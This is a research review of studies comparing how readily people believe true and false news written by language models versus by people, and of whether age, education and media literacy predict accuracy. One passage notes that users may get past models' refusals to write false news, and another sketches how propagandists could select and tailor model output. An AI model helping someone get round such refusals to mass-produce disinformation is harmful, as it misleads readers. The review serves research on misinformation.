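*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a later JudgeGPT analysis of 504 participants, found a similar pattern. Participants recognised 44.6% of true machine-written texts as machine-written and 58.6% of false ones. They judged whether these texts were true or false correctly 65.8% of the time for the true texts and 75.1% for the false ones. Accuracy in judging whether texts were fake fell from 71.2% in a participant's first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy in judging authorship stayed at about 56%. Some of that fall may reflect a change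 in who was responding, since not everyone judged 30 texts.

### Early comparisons with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Research on how believable machine-written news is began with much weaker models than today's. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested GPT-2. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which made the model. According to their methods appendix, the first experiment began in July 2019 and compared a New York Times story about North Korea with texts GPT-2 wrote from prompts of one or two sentences. They used three versions of the model, with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

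Kreps and colleagues concluded that people largely could not tell machine-written text from human-written text. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* reports that readers could spot grammatical or factual errors in GPT-2's stories and still find them believable. So even a weak model's text could pass for a newspaper's. But the human-written text was genuine reporting, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-2 wrote more believable falsehoods than people do.

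Spitale and colleagues found a small difference between false tweets written by GPT-3 and those written by Twitter users. Participants wrongly accepted 11% of GPT-3's and 8% of the users'. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* interprets this as showing that the model was better at misinforming people.

Participants were more willing to believe GPT-3's tweets than those by Twitter users, and the difference was larger for true tweets. They accepted 84% of GPT-3's true tweets but only 72% of those by Twitter users. The average scores imply a discernment (d′) of about 2.2 for GPT-3's tweets and 2.0 for human ones. A reader who saw only GPT-3's tweets would believe slightly more falsehoods but make fewer mistakes overall than one who saw only human tweets.

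### Two comparisons with GPT-4

In two studies, people found false claims written by GPT-4 less believable than those written by humans. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, after GPT-3 and its variants.

In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19. Ten came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study, and GPT-4 wrote the other ten. Participants rated the human-written statements as accurate 49.6% of the time and GPT-4's 36.3% of the time. They were about equally willing to share the two kinds (11.6% and 11.9%).

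All 20 statements were false, so participants may have believed GPT-4's statements less either because they were better at telling true from false or because they were more doubtful of anything written in that style.

#### What the OECD figures cover

The OECD's Truth Quest survey also included claims written by GPT-4. Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news* reports that participants classified 68% of AI-generated statements correctly, compared with 63% of human-generated ones. The survey's overall score was 60%, which is lower than both figures and so cannot be their average.

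The OECD paper clears up most of the confusion. Lesher and colleagues give 68% as the score for all of GPT-4's claims, true and false. But 63% is the score for GPT-4's *true* claims, so Swissinfo seems to have attached it to the wrong group. The like-for-like comparison is:

| Type of claim | Written by people | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 63% |
| Disinformation | 64% | 74% |
| Both | about 60% | 68% |

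The 60% in the last row is a simple average of the two scores above it. The survey's overall score also happens to be 60%, but that score appears to leave out GPT-4's claims, because the scores for the various types of human-written claim average about 60%. The advantage for GPT-4's claims was therefore about eight percentage points, not five.

That advantage appeared in only two of the three subjects. Participants correctly classified 77% of GPT-4's claims about the environment and 75% of those about health, which was 18 and 15 points higher than for human-written claims. They correctly classified only 53% of its claims about international affairs, about five points lower than for human-written claims.

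GPT-4 wrote 12 of the 54 claims behind these results, or four per subject. If participants had got one of the four right 20% of the time instead of 80%, the average for that subject would have fallen by 15 points. The survey's many participants make the scores for these claims very precise, but 12 claims are a tiny sample of what GPT-4 could write. Two communication researchers quoted by Swissinfo also objected that the statements were not public, which makes it hard to judge whether any were unusual.

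Lesher and colleagues suggest that models repeat common patterns, which makes their false claims easier to spot, and that GPT-4's safety measures may have led it to produce milder or more obvious falsehoods. Neither suggestion explains why GPT-4's true claims were also easier to judge. This may be because the human-written claims came from fact-checkers, who have little reason to check a claim that nobody doubts. The true human-written claims may therefore have sounded unusually implausible.

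### A European comparison with GPT-4o

The largest recent comparison found almost no difference between news written by people and news written by a model. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each participant rated eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Four were written by people and four by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and each set had two true items and two false ones.

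Participants rated 47% of GPT-4o's items and 44% of the human-written ones as mostly or completely real. Stefkovics and Gere had predicted the opposite, but the difference was small. GPT-4o's version raised belief by 0.08 standard deviations when the item was true and by 0.07 when it was false. True and false items were therefore no harder to tell apart when GPT-4o wrote them, with a gap in belief of 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 for the human-written items.

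The next table compares the four studies. In each cell, the first number is for text written by people and the second is for text written by a model.

| Study and model | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues, GPT-3 | 72%, 84% | 8%, 11% | d′ 2.0, 2.2 |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, GPT-4 | No true items | 50%, 36% | Not measurable |
| Lesher and colleagues, GPT-4 | 56%, 63% | 36%, 26% | d′ 0.5, 1.0 |
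| Stefkovics and Gere, GPT-4o (average rating from 1 to 4) | 2.56, 2.63 | 2.12, 2.17 | Gap of 0.50, 0.51 standard deviations |

(The values of d′ are calculated from average scores, and two of the average ratings are worked out from the other published averages.)

The studies disagree about whether people believe a model's false news more or less than a person's, but none found lower discernment for the model's text. Results also differ much more between studies than between human and model text. People wrongly accepted 8% of the human-written falsehoods in one study and 50% in another, so the choice of claims and participants matters far more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

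JudgeGPT adds little to this comparison because about 98% of the texts in the analysis reported in *Can Humans Tell?* were machine-written. If participants saw a random selection, only around 50 of their 2,318 judgements were about text written by a person.

### Cues that change when a model writes

Readers use many signs to decide whether to trust a text. A model can remove some of them, imitate others and leave some unchanged.

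Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that grammatical errors may help explain why their result differs from that of Spitale and colleagues. People's tweets may contain such errors, which readers can take as signs of a false story, while news items rarely do. Spelling mistakes could have the same effect. A model that writes without errors would then have an advantage on Twitter but not in news. The tweet results fit this explanation only partly. GPT-3's false tweets were three points more believable than human ones and its true tweets 12 points more, so if mistakes mattered, they mainly made people's true tweets look unreliable.

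*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* describes research in which GPT-3's misinformation about COVID-19 was more emotional and used more eye-catching language than the human-written misinformation it was based on. Readers could treat such language as a warning sign, but people can tell a model to write in the dry style of a news agency. Schlippe and colleagues summarise research that found irrelevant content and errors of common sense to be more reliable signs of machine text than bad grammar, but better models make fewer such errors.

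A language model can invent names, dates and quotations for a false story much faster than a person can. Stefkovics and Gere asked GPT-4o to expand on a headline with more detail, and people believed the results slightly more. But the GPT-4o items also had AI-generated pictures, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the added detail made the difference. Detail can also help careful readers check a story, since they can ask a hospital named in it whether it is true.

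Repetition can make claims more believable. The false claims that fact-checkers collect have usually circulated already, whereas a model may invent one that nobody has seen. This could partly explain why GPT-4's false statements were less convincing in the COVID-19 experiment, although some of them repeated well-known rumours, such as the claim that vaccines cause infertility.

A model can also make a new claim familiar by rewording it hundreds of times, so that readers see it often without noticing any copying. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* tests the prediction that people are more willing to share a claim after seeing varied, AI-written versions of it than after seeing it repeated word for word. Experiments that show each claim only once can't detect any such effect.

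Better writing doesn't give an unknown website the reputation of a newspaper. But in *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth and colleagues suggest that someone could use true machine-written news to build trust in a source before publishing false stories there. This is plausible but untested, and single-headline experiments can't test it.

Readers may also see a label saying that an AI wrote the text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels on 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a label saying "false". Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that an AI had written the headline without human supervision, not that the headline was false.

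In the OECD survey, an AI label on true, human-written claims made almost no difference on average (55% judged them correctly with the label and 56% without). But 59% of people who thought AI would benefit their lives accepted the labelled claim, compared with 52% of those who disagreed. A label stating who wrote a text can therefore affect whether people believe it, in a direction that depends partly on their opinion of AI.

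### Prompts, editing and the choice of comparison

"Machine-written false news" can mean very different things, depending on what researchers ask a model to write. Bashardoust and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "an incorrect statement about COVID-19", but did not ask for it to be convincing. One statement it produced was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or places with low humidity. Lesher and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of disinformation and asked for two examples of a "surprising short claim", one true and one that fitted the definition. Asking for a surprising claim may well produce one that is hard to believe.

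Stefkovics and Gere gave GPT-4o existing headlines to expand, so the false ideas came from people and the experiment tested how well the model retold them. Local experts then translated every item from English into the other languages, which probably removed some of the differences in style between the model and human writers. Both choices make a small difference between model-written and human-written news more likely.

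Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a more systematic method in *Industrialized Deception*. Their software, RogueGPT, varies the model, style, format and temperature (a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less predictable) and records the settings for each text. Researchers can then check whether a result holds for more than one prompt.

Language models don't always produce false content when asked for misleading content. Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 102 false tweets and got 80 that were false. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that an audit of 150 AI-generated news items meant to be misleading found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, eight misleading and none verifiably false. Unless researchers check the items, they could count readers as fooled for believing something true.

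#### Editing and selection

Propagandists can choose and edit what a model writes. Suppose a model writes 100 false headlines. Readers believe them 30% of the time on average, but believe the most convincing ten 60% of the time. A researcher who picks ten at random will report a rate of about 30%, while a propagandist who tries out all 100 on a few readers and publishes the most convincing ten will be believed 60% of the time.

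Most of the studies used lightly edited text. Lesher and colleagues made only cosmetic changes, such as removing capital letters, because they wanted to imitate mass production without human help. Spitale and colleagues removed the tweets in which GPT-3 had not followed instructions, which made the remaining tweets fit their category but did not necessarily make them more convincing. The findings therefore apply more to unsupervised output than to text a skilled person produces with a model.

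The human-written claims, by contrast, had already been filtered. A false claim usually reaches a fact-checker because many people have shared it, so the thousands of dull or absurd falsehoods that nobody shared are missing. Comparing widely shared claims with a model's first attempts favours the human writers. This may largely explain why GPT-4's false claims did worse in two studies, and why GPT-3's did slightly better against tweets that researchers had found by searching Twitter.

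In a fairer experiment, researchers would give people and a model the same brief, such as writing a believable false story about a local hospital. Fact-checkers would confirm which stories were false, and the researchers would add true stories written by people and by the model. They would then edit both the human and the model stories, or neither.

### What is known about the models of late 2026

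There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged true and false news from the strongest models of late 2026. Even *Interrupting the Chain*, published in August 2026, tested seven models, none newer than GPT-4o.

Two newer papers, both from October 2026, don't fill the gap. *Beyond Belief* tests whether language models, not people, can recognise misleading content. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reports an evaluation in which 2,058 personas simulated by a language model rated claims from fact-checkers as more believable than AI-generated ones. This matches the COVID-19 experiment with GPT-4, but simulated personas may not judge news as real people of the same age do.

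Newer models have little room to make authorship harder to judge, because readers' accuracy was already close to chance with GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Can Humans Tell?*, text from small models with 7 billion parameters seemed about as human to readers as text from GPT-4o.

Readers still did better than chance at judging whether a story was true, so a more capable model could make that task harder. It could look up the real names, places and dates that make a story plausible, and avoid the common-sense errors that gave earlier models away. It might also refuse more requests for false news. A skilled user who gets past such refusals can probably now produce more believable false stories than those in the published experiments. But nobody has measured how much more believable they are, and even perfect prose would do little to make readers believe a claim they know is wrong.

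### Believing a story and changing one's mind

Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure whether people's opinions have changed, for example about a tax, whereas headline experiments measure whether people think a claim is true. Persuasion research is sometimes taken as evidence about machine-written fake news, but a model can change someone's opinion with true statements alone, and someone can believe a false report about a bridge collapse without changing any opinion.

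In a conversation, a model can also do things that a headline can't, such as ask why someone opposes the tax, answer that objection and try another argument if the first fails. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* cites research in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively than human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponents. The same model's false claims about COVID-19 were less believable than human-written ones.

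Kreps and colleagues report that readers in their GPT-2 experiments found the model's news stories credible, but that reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy.

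## Whether age, education and media literacy predict judgements of machine-written news

Differences by age and education probably hold, at least partly, for false news written by language models. The best evidence comes from the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), because a model wrote its false headlines and older and better-educated volunteers still scored higher. There is little evidence about longer articles and newer models. The experiments mostly tested young or well-educated people, and some of their published results contradict each other.

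### The argument for carrying the findings over

Applying findings about human-written false news to machine-written stories requires three premises:

1. Some groups do better because they have a lasting skill at judging news, and not because of how a study recruited people or chose its headlines.
2. That skill relies on signs that still separate true news from false when a model does the writing.
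3. The people in the studies resemble those who will come across machine-written false news.

Suppose Helen, a retired nurse, is good at spotting false health stories. If she relies on knowing how vaccines are tested, more polished writing won't often fool her, but if she relies on spelling mistakes and capital letters, she will lose her advantage once a model writes the stories. If she is also unusually confident online for her age, we can't infer much from her results about other retired people, whether a person or a model wrote the stories.

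The argument is a sensible starting point, since whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But each premise could be wrong on its own, and the evidence differs from one to the next.

### What the MIST already shows

GPT-2 wrote the false headlines in the MIST, so Kyrychenko and colleagues' results for over 66,000 volunteers concern machine-written falsehoods. Generation Z and people with less schooling scored lower, which is direct evidence that both patterns can appear with machine-written text. Some of the evidence on media literacy also involves machine-written text, because Qian and colleagues included MIST headlines among the posts they used to compare tested and self-rated literacy.

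Results from the MIST also suggest that the same people do well whether a machine or a person wrote the false headlines. MIST scores correlated with scores on a test of COVID-19 headlines, whose false items presumably came from people, about as strongly as with the same people's MIST scores eight to nine months later. The long gap probably weakened the second correlation, which makes the first look slightly stronger by comparison, but the two tests clearly measure something in common.

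GPT-2 wrote all of the MIST's false headlines, and people wrote all of the true ones. Someone who recognised GPT-2's style could therefore get a perfect score without thinking about whether any headline was true. Probably few people could recognise the style from a single headline, but the test cannot rule out that some people did.

The researchers' filtering of the headlines may also have enlarged the differences between groups. Randomly chosen GPT-2 headlines would probably distinguish between people less well, and headlines that experts find easy may also be easy for educated people.

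The MIST tests people on headlines from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and a headline has little room for invented detail. Its results therefore can't show which groups would be better at judging a full article from a newer model.

### Whether the differences reflect a lasting skill

Some people are better than others at recognising machine-written text. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, studied 194 Americans aged 18 to 34. Participants saw 96 short news texts and said whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the texts came from trusted news organisations, scientific journals and blogs, and half came from ChatGPT. Participants were right 57% of the time on average, but the best tenth were right more than 70% of the time.

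Participants with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were better at telling human-written text from machine-written text. Chein and colleagues measured fluid intelligence with nine visual pattern puzzles, and their published figures imply a correlation of about 0.30 between the two abilities. Hubeny and colleagues found an equally strong link between analytical thinking and telling true political headlines from false ones, so general reasoning may help with both tasks.

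Heavy users of smartphones and social media more often mistook AI text for human text, but their overall ability to tell the two apart was not significantly worse. They may have been readier to answer "human". The link comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

These results concern authorship, not truth, and the age limit of 34 rules out any comparison with older readers.

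A lasting skill may help with only one kind of material. Vanderbilt University's *new study examines why some people can more easily detect ai imagery* (2026) reports that people who were better at recognising objects were also better at spotting AI-generated images. The psychologist Isabel Gauthier calls this ability "a stable trait". It could help with a fake photograph of a flood, but it is hard to see how it would help with a false written report about one.

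Older people in the pooled American experiments were more inclined to answer "false", which helped them reject false headlines. This response bias doesn't depend on clues in the text, so it should also lead them to reject more stories written by a language model, both true and false, even if any skill at telling them apart doesn't carry over. Researchers who tested only false machine-written stories could mistake this bias for skill.

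### Conflicting results from JudgeGPT

JudgeGPT should provide some of the most direct evidence, because its participants state their age, education and familiarity with fake news before judging mostly machine-written texts. Familiarity is the closest of these to media literacy, but participants rate it themselves, from "completely unfamiliar" to "completely familiar".

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people more familiar with fake news judged its truth more accurately. *Can Humans Tell?*, by the same researchers, reports an identical correlation, but their *Interrupting the Chain* reports a much weaker one.

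| Paper | Participants | Judgements | Correlation between familiarity and accuracy about truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eroding the Truth-Default* | 154 | 918 | 0.29 |
| *Can Humans Tell?* | 1,054 | 2,318 | 0.29 |
| *Interrupting the Chain* | 504 | 2,438 | Weaker than 0.12 |

In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth and colleagues call the link between familiarity and accuracy negligible. They add that age has no significant correlation with accuracy.

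#### Numbers that do not fit together

*Can Humans Tell?* reports 1,054 participants and 2,318 judgements, but these counts cannot both be right as described. According to the paper, every participant judged at least five texts, half judged 12 or more, and a quarter judged 22 or more. The five-text minimum alone would give at least 5,270 judgements, and the three figures together require nearly 12,000, about five times the number reported.

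Other figures suggest that the paper combines results from different versions of a growing dataset:

- Its comparison of six language models uses 2,355 judgements, more than the reported total for all texts. This is exactly the number of judgements that *Interrupting the Chain* lists for six models.
- The correlations of familiarity with accuracy about truth (0.29) and about authorship (0.35) are the same as in the study of 154 people. This could happen by chance with seven times as many people, but it is unlikely.
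- A correlation of −0.10 between political extremity and accuracy has a p-value of 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large 12% of the time. With 1,054 people, the p-value would be about 0.001. The published value fits a sample of about 240.

The correlation of 0.29 therefore should not count as a finding from over a thousand people, or as two separate findings.

#### Accuracy or suspicion

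It is also unclear whether the 0.29 is a correlation with accuracy. Both papers describe it that way in the text, but their figure captions refer to correlations with "judgment scores", which could mean slider positions. If so, the 0.29 might show only that people familiar with fake news call more things fake.

Almost all the texts in *Can Humans Tell?* were machine-written, so someone who answered "machine" every time would nearly always be right. Accuracy in judging authorship therefore mostly measures how readily people suspect that a text is machine-written. Judgements of truth would have a similar problem if most of the texts were false, but the paper does not say what proportion were false.

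*Interrupting the Chain* reports suspicion and accuracy separately. Participants more familiar with fake news were more inclined to think a machine had written a text (a correlation of 0.20), but familiarity had little relation to accuracy. This makes the negligible link more believable than the link of 0.29. The result does not show that media literacy is useless, because knowing about fake news is different from knowing how to check a story.

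#### The missing age result

The claim that age made no difference is hard to assess because Loth and colleagues give no correlation, margin of error or age range for it. They cite Loth (2026), in *The Indistinguishability Threshold*, as the source.

JudgeGPT could easily miss a real age difference, so the lack of a significant one is weak evidence that age doesn't matter. The 504 participants in *Interrupting the Chain* judged about five texts each, and a score based on five answers depends heavily on luck. If age mattered as much as in the pooled American experiments, its correlation with such a score would be only about 0.14. An 80% chance of detecting that would require about 400 people, and more if most were of similar age.

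The platform's archived data include each participant's age and education, and whether each text was true. Researchers with access could calculate discernment and response bias for each age and education group, at least for machine-written text.

### Whether readers' signs of truth still work

In a study by Schlippe and colleagues, people found full false articles written by GPT-4o slightly more believable than true ones. The researchers used the model to write a false version of each of ten true articles from South African news outlets. They then asked 89 people to rate all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The false articles averaged 3.37 and the true ones 3.27.

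To test whether local knowledge helps, Schlippe and colleagues also compared 56 South Africans with 33 people from other countries. They report that the South Africans were better at recognising true news and worse at recognising false news. The table shows average ratings, converted back from the published error scores.

| Participants | True articles | False articles |
|---|---|---|
| South African | 3.41 | 3.49 |
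| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Neither group rated true articles above false ones. South Africans gave both kinds higher ratings, so they seemed better at judging true articles and worse at judging false ones. The groups therefore differed mainly in how much they trusted the news. South Africans came slightly closer to rating true articles above false ones, but with so few people and articles this could easily be chance.

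Participants also said what had influenced each rating. South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic equally often when right and when wrong (15.5% each). Participants from other countries cited the quality of the writing slightly more often when wrong (26.9%) than when right (22.1%). The most promising sign for them was logical coherence, which they cited more often when right (20.0%) than when wrong (11.7%), but it did not help South Africans.

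In a computer analysis, the false versions of the articles were still more negative in tone than the true ones, but participants did not find them less believable.

Knowledge may still help readers judge some machine-written news. Each false version in the study kept the subject and general structure of a true article and changed or added some claims. One, for example, attributed an invented motive for an official's accusations to unnamed insiders. A reader can know a lot about South African politics and still have no way of knowing that those insiders don't exist. Wholly invented stories may be easier to reject. The study also had no false articles written by people, so it can't show whether readers would have spotted those more easily than GPT-4o's.

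The results can't show whether age predicts judgements of machine-written news, because 61 of the 89 participants were 18 to 24, only three were 45 to 54 and none were older. Schlippe and colleagues recorded participants' education levels but did not report how well people at each level did.

#### When nearly everyone is guessing

Group differences are hard to detect in an experiment where people do little better than chance. If the articles contain no usable signs of whether they are true, careful and careless readers will both get about half right, even though the careful readers would do better on articles that had such signs.

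The same happens to a lesser degree when the signs are weak. In a hypothetical example, a set of machine-written articles reduces the discernment of both the 26-year-old and the 57-year-old from the pooled American experiments by 80%, and neither has a response bias.

| | Ordinary headlines | Much harder articles |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment at 26 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Discernment at 57 | 1.38 | 0.28 |
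| Accuracy at 26 | 69% | 54% |
| Accuracy at 57 | 75% | 56% |
| People needed in each age group | About 40 | About 770 |

The last row shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if each person judged 20 items. Real studies would need more, because this number accounts only for chance in each person's 20 answers. An experiment with 100 people in each group would probably detect the difference for ordinary headlines but miss it for the harder articles. The researchers might then conclude that age no longer mattered, although the older readers would still have 38% more discernment.

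A few people can also do well even when the group average is near chance. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, asked 69 translators to judge three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT and one by a person. The average results were inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the AI stories from the human one, a share Farrell reports as statistically significant. The study tested judgements of authorship, using fiction rather than news, and three stories are too few to show that any particular translator would succeed again.

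#### Differences between countries

The OECD's Truth Quest survey shows that group differences can change when a model writes the claims. Lesher and colleagues report results for GPT-4's claims by country and subject, but their main findings do not break these results down by age or education. The country results still show whether a group that does badly with human-written claims also does badly with a model's.

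France scored 55% at recognising disinformation written by people, well below the average of 64%. Its score for disinformation written by GPT-4 was 18 percentage points higher, at about 73%, almost the same as the average of 74%.

Finland had the highest overall score in the survey but one of the lowest for true claims written by GPT-4, while Brazil and Colombia had low overall scores but were among the best at accepting those claims. Response bias may explain much of this. Finns did unusually well on satire and disinformation but were only average on true claims written by humans, so they seem to have been inclined to answer "false".

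These comparisons rest on only six true and six false claims by GPT-4. French readers may have done well because those six false claims happened to be easy to recognise in France. The results show that group differences sometimes fail to carry over, but not how often.

The survey could provide much better evidence about age and education. Each participant judged several of GPT-4's claims, and the OECD recorded everyone's age and schooling. A new analysis could directly compare the gaps between age and education groups for human and AI claims.

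#### Which advantages are likely to last

Older readers' advantage in judging political news seems to come partly from knowledge, so it should persist with machine-written news better than an advantage based on style would. It should still help when a model makes factual mistakes, but it will help less when the model gets the background right and invents only a private conversation.

Knowing which publishers to trust and checking a story elsewhere should also remain useful. These parts of media literacy may become more valuable as the text itself contains fewer clues. But most of the experiments hid the publisher or discouraged searching, so they could not measure this benefit.

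It is less clear whether the education gap will persist for machine-written news. Educated people may do better because they reason more carefully, in which case they should keep some of their advantage as long as false stories contain contradictions or implausible claims. But they may instead do better because they notice clumsy writing, and a model that writes fluently could remove that advantage. The MIST results can't distinguish between these explanations.

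### Whether the people tested resemble likely readers

The participants in these experiments were younger than the public, more educated, or both. In *Can Humans Tell?*, 68% had been to university and 74% were European. Chein and colleagues excluded everyone over 34. The MIST volunteers included many older people, but they had all chosen to take a misinformation test.

Older Americans visit untrustworthy websites more often than younger ones and may therefore also see more machine-written false news. But visits to problematic sites with AI-generated content were still rare in 2024, so a different group could turn out to see most of it.

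Comparing separate studies of younger and older people would not solve the problem. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* points out that existing studies of AI text differ in almost every respect, including the language, the type of text, the model and the people tested. A difference between two studies' results could come from any of these.

Older people may also have much less experience with language models. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of the 56 younger participants (84%) had used one, compared with nine of the 74 older participants (12%). The sample was small, and the experiment was about moral dilemmas, not news.

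It is unclear whether this inexperience makes people worse at judging machine-written news. Someone who has used a chatbot may know that it can invent a quotation, but readers can doubt an implausible claim without recognising that a model wrote it. In Chein and colleagues' study, the heaviest users of phones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human text. The older participants in the moral dilemma experiment trusted AI about as much as the younger ones did.

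Attitudes to AI could create a small age difference in how people judge stories labelled as written by a model. In the OECD survey, 39% of people aged 18 to 34 thought AI would have a positive effect on their lives, compared with 22% of those aged 55 and over. People who held this view were seven percentage points more likely than those who disagreed to accept a true claim labelled as AI-generated. Even if the attitude caused that whole gap, it would make younger people only about one percentage point more likely to accept such a claim.

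Propagandists can also ask a model to write for a particular audience. A false story about pensions may appeal more to older readers, and one about student loans to younger ones. Older people might judge stories more accurately in an experiment that gives everyone the same general stories, yet still be fooled by a campaign aimed at them. None of the experiments described here compared age groups on stories tailored to each group.

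### How to test the argument directly

A direct test would have the same groups judge both human-written and machine-written news, then check whether the gaps between groups differ for the two kinds of text, which statisticians call an interaction. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* reports a similar test in medicine, in which 129 people rated the empathy of hospital discharge texts written by clinicians and by GPT-5. They preferred the clinicians' texts, and this preference did not depend significantly on age or education. The sample was probably too small to detect a modest interaction, and the study measured perceived empathy rather than belief, but the same analysis would work for news.

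Researchers would first need a large set of true and false stories, written by people and a current model from the same briefs. With about 200 stories, a few odd ones would affect the results much less than they could with the OECD's 12 AI claims. Each participant could judge 40 stories picked at random, with ten true and ten false ones by people and the same number by the model. Researchers could test the stories beforehand to ensure that people did clearly better than chance but made enough mistakes for differences to show.

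Researchers should recruit plenty of people over 70 and people who left school early, preferably offline. They should also balance education levels within each age group, because older generations had fewer chances to go to university. A test of media literacy would be more useful than self-ratings.

The next table shows how researchers could interpret some possible results. The percentages are invented.

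| Younger and older readers' accuracy on human-written news | Their accuracy on machine-written news | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 69%, 75% | 69%, 75% | The age difference carries over |
| 69%, 75% | 54%, 56% | The machine-written stories are harder for everyone, which hides most of the difference |
| 69%, 75% | 69%, 70% | Older readers have lost signs that they used more than younger readers did |

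Researchers should report discernment and response bias as well as accuracy. They would also need at least 350 people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the age gap from six percentage points to three.

Some additions would test the premises separately. Researchers could test people again six months later with new stories to see whether they have a lasting skill. If the same skill works for both kinds of author, a person's score on human-written news should predict their later score on machine-written news almost as well as it predicts their later score on human-written news.

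To find out which signs readers use, researchers could show the publisher to a random half of participants and, in a separate random draw, choose half who may search for more information. They could also add spelling mistakes to some of the model's stories and remove them from some of the human ones. If mistakes widened the education gap for both human and model stories, that would suggest educated readers rely more on spelling mistakes.

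Researchers could find out whether the sample resembles likely readers by asking participants to share their browsing records. They could then check whether those who visit sites with machine-written false news judge it as well as others of the same age and education.
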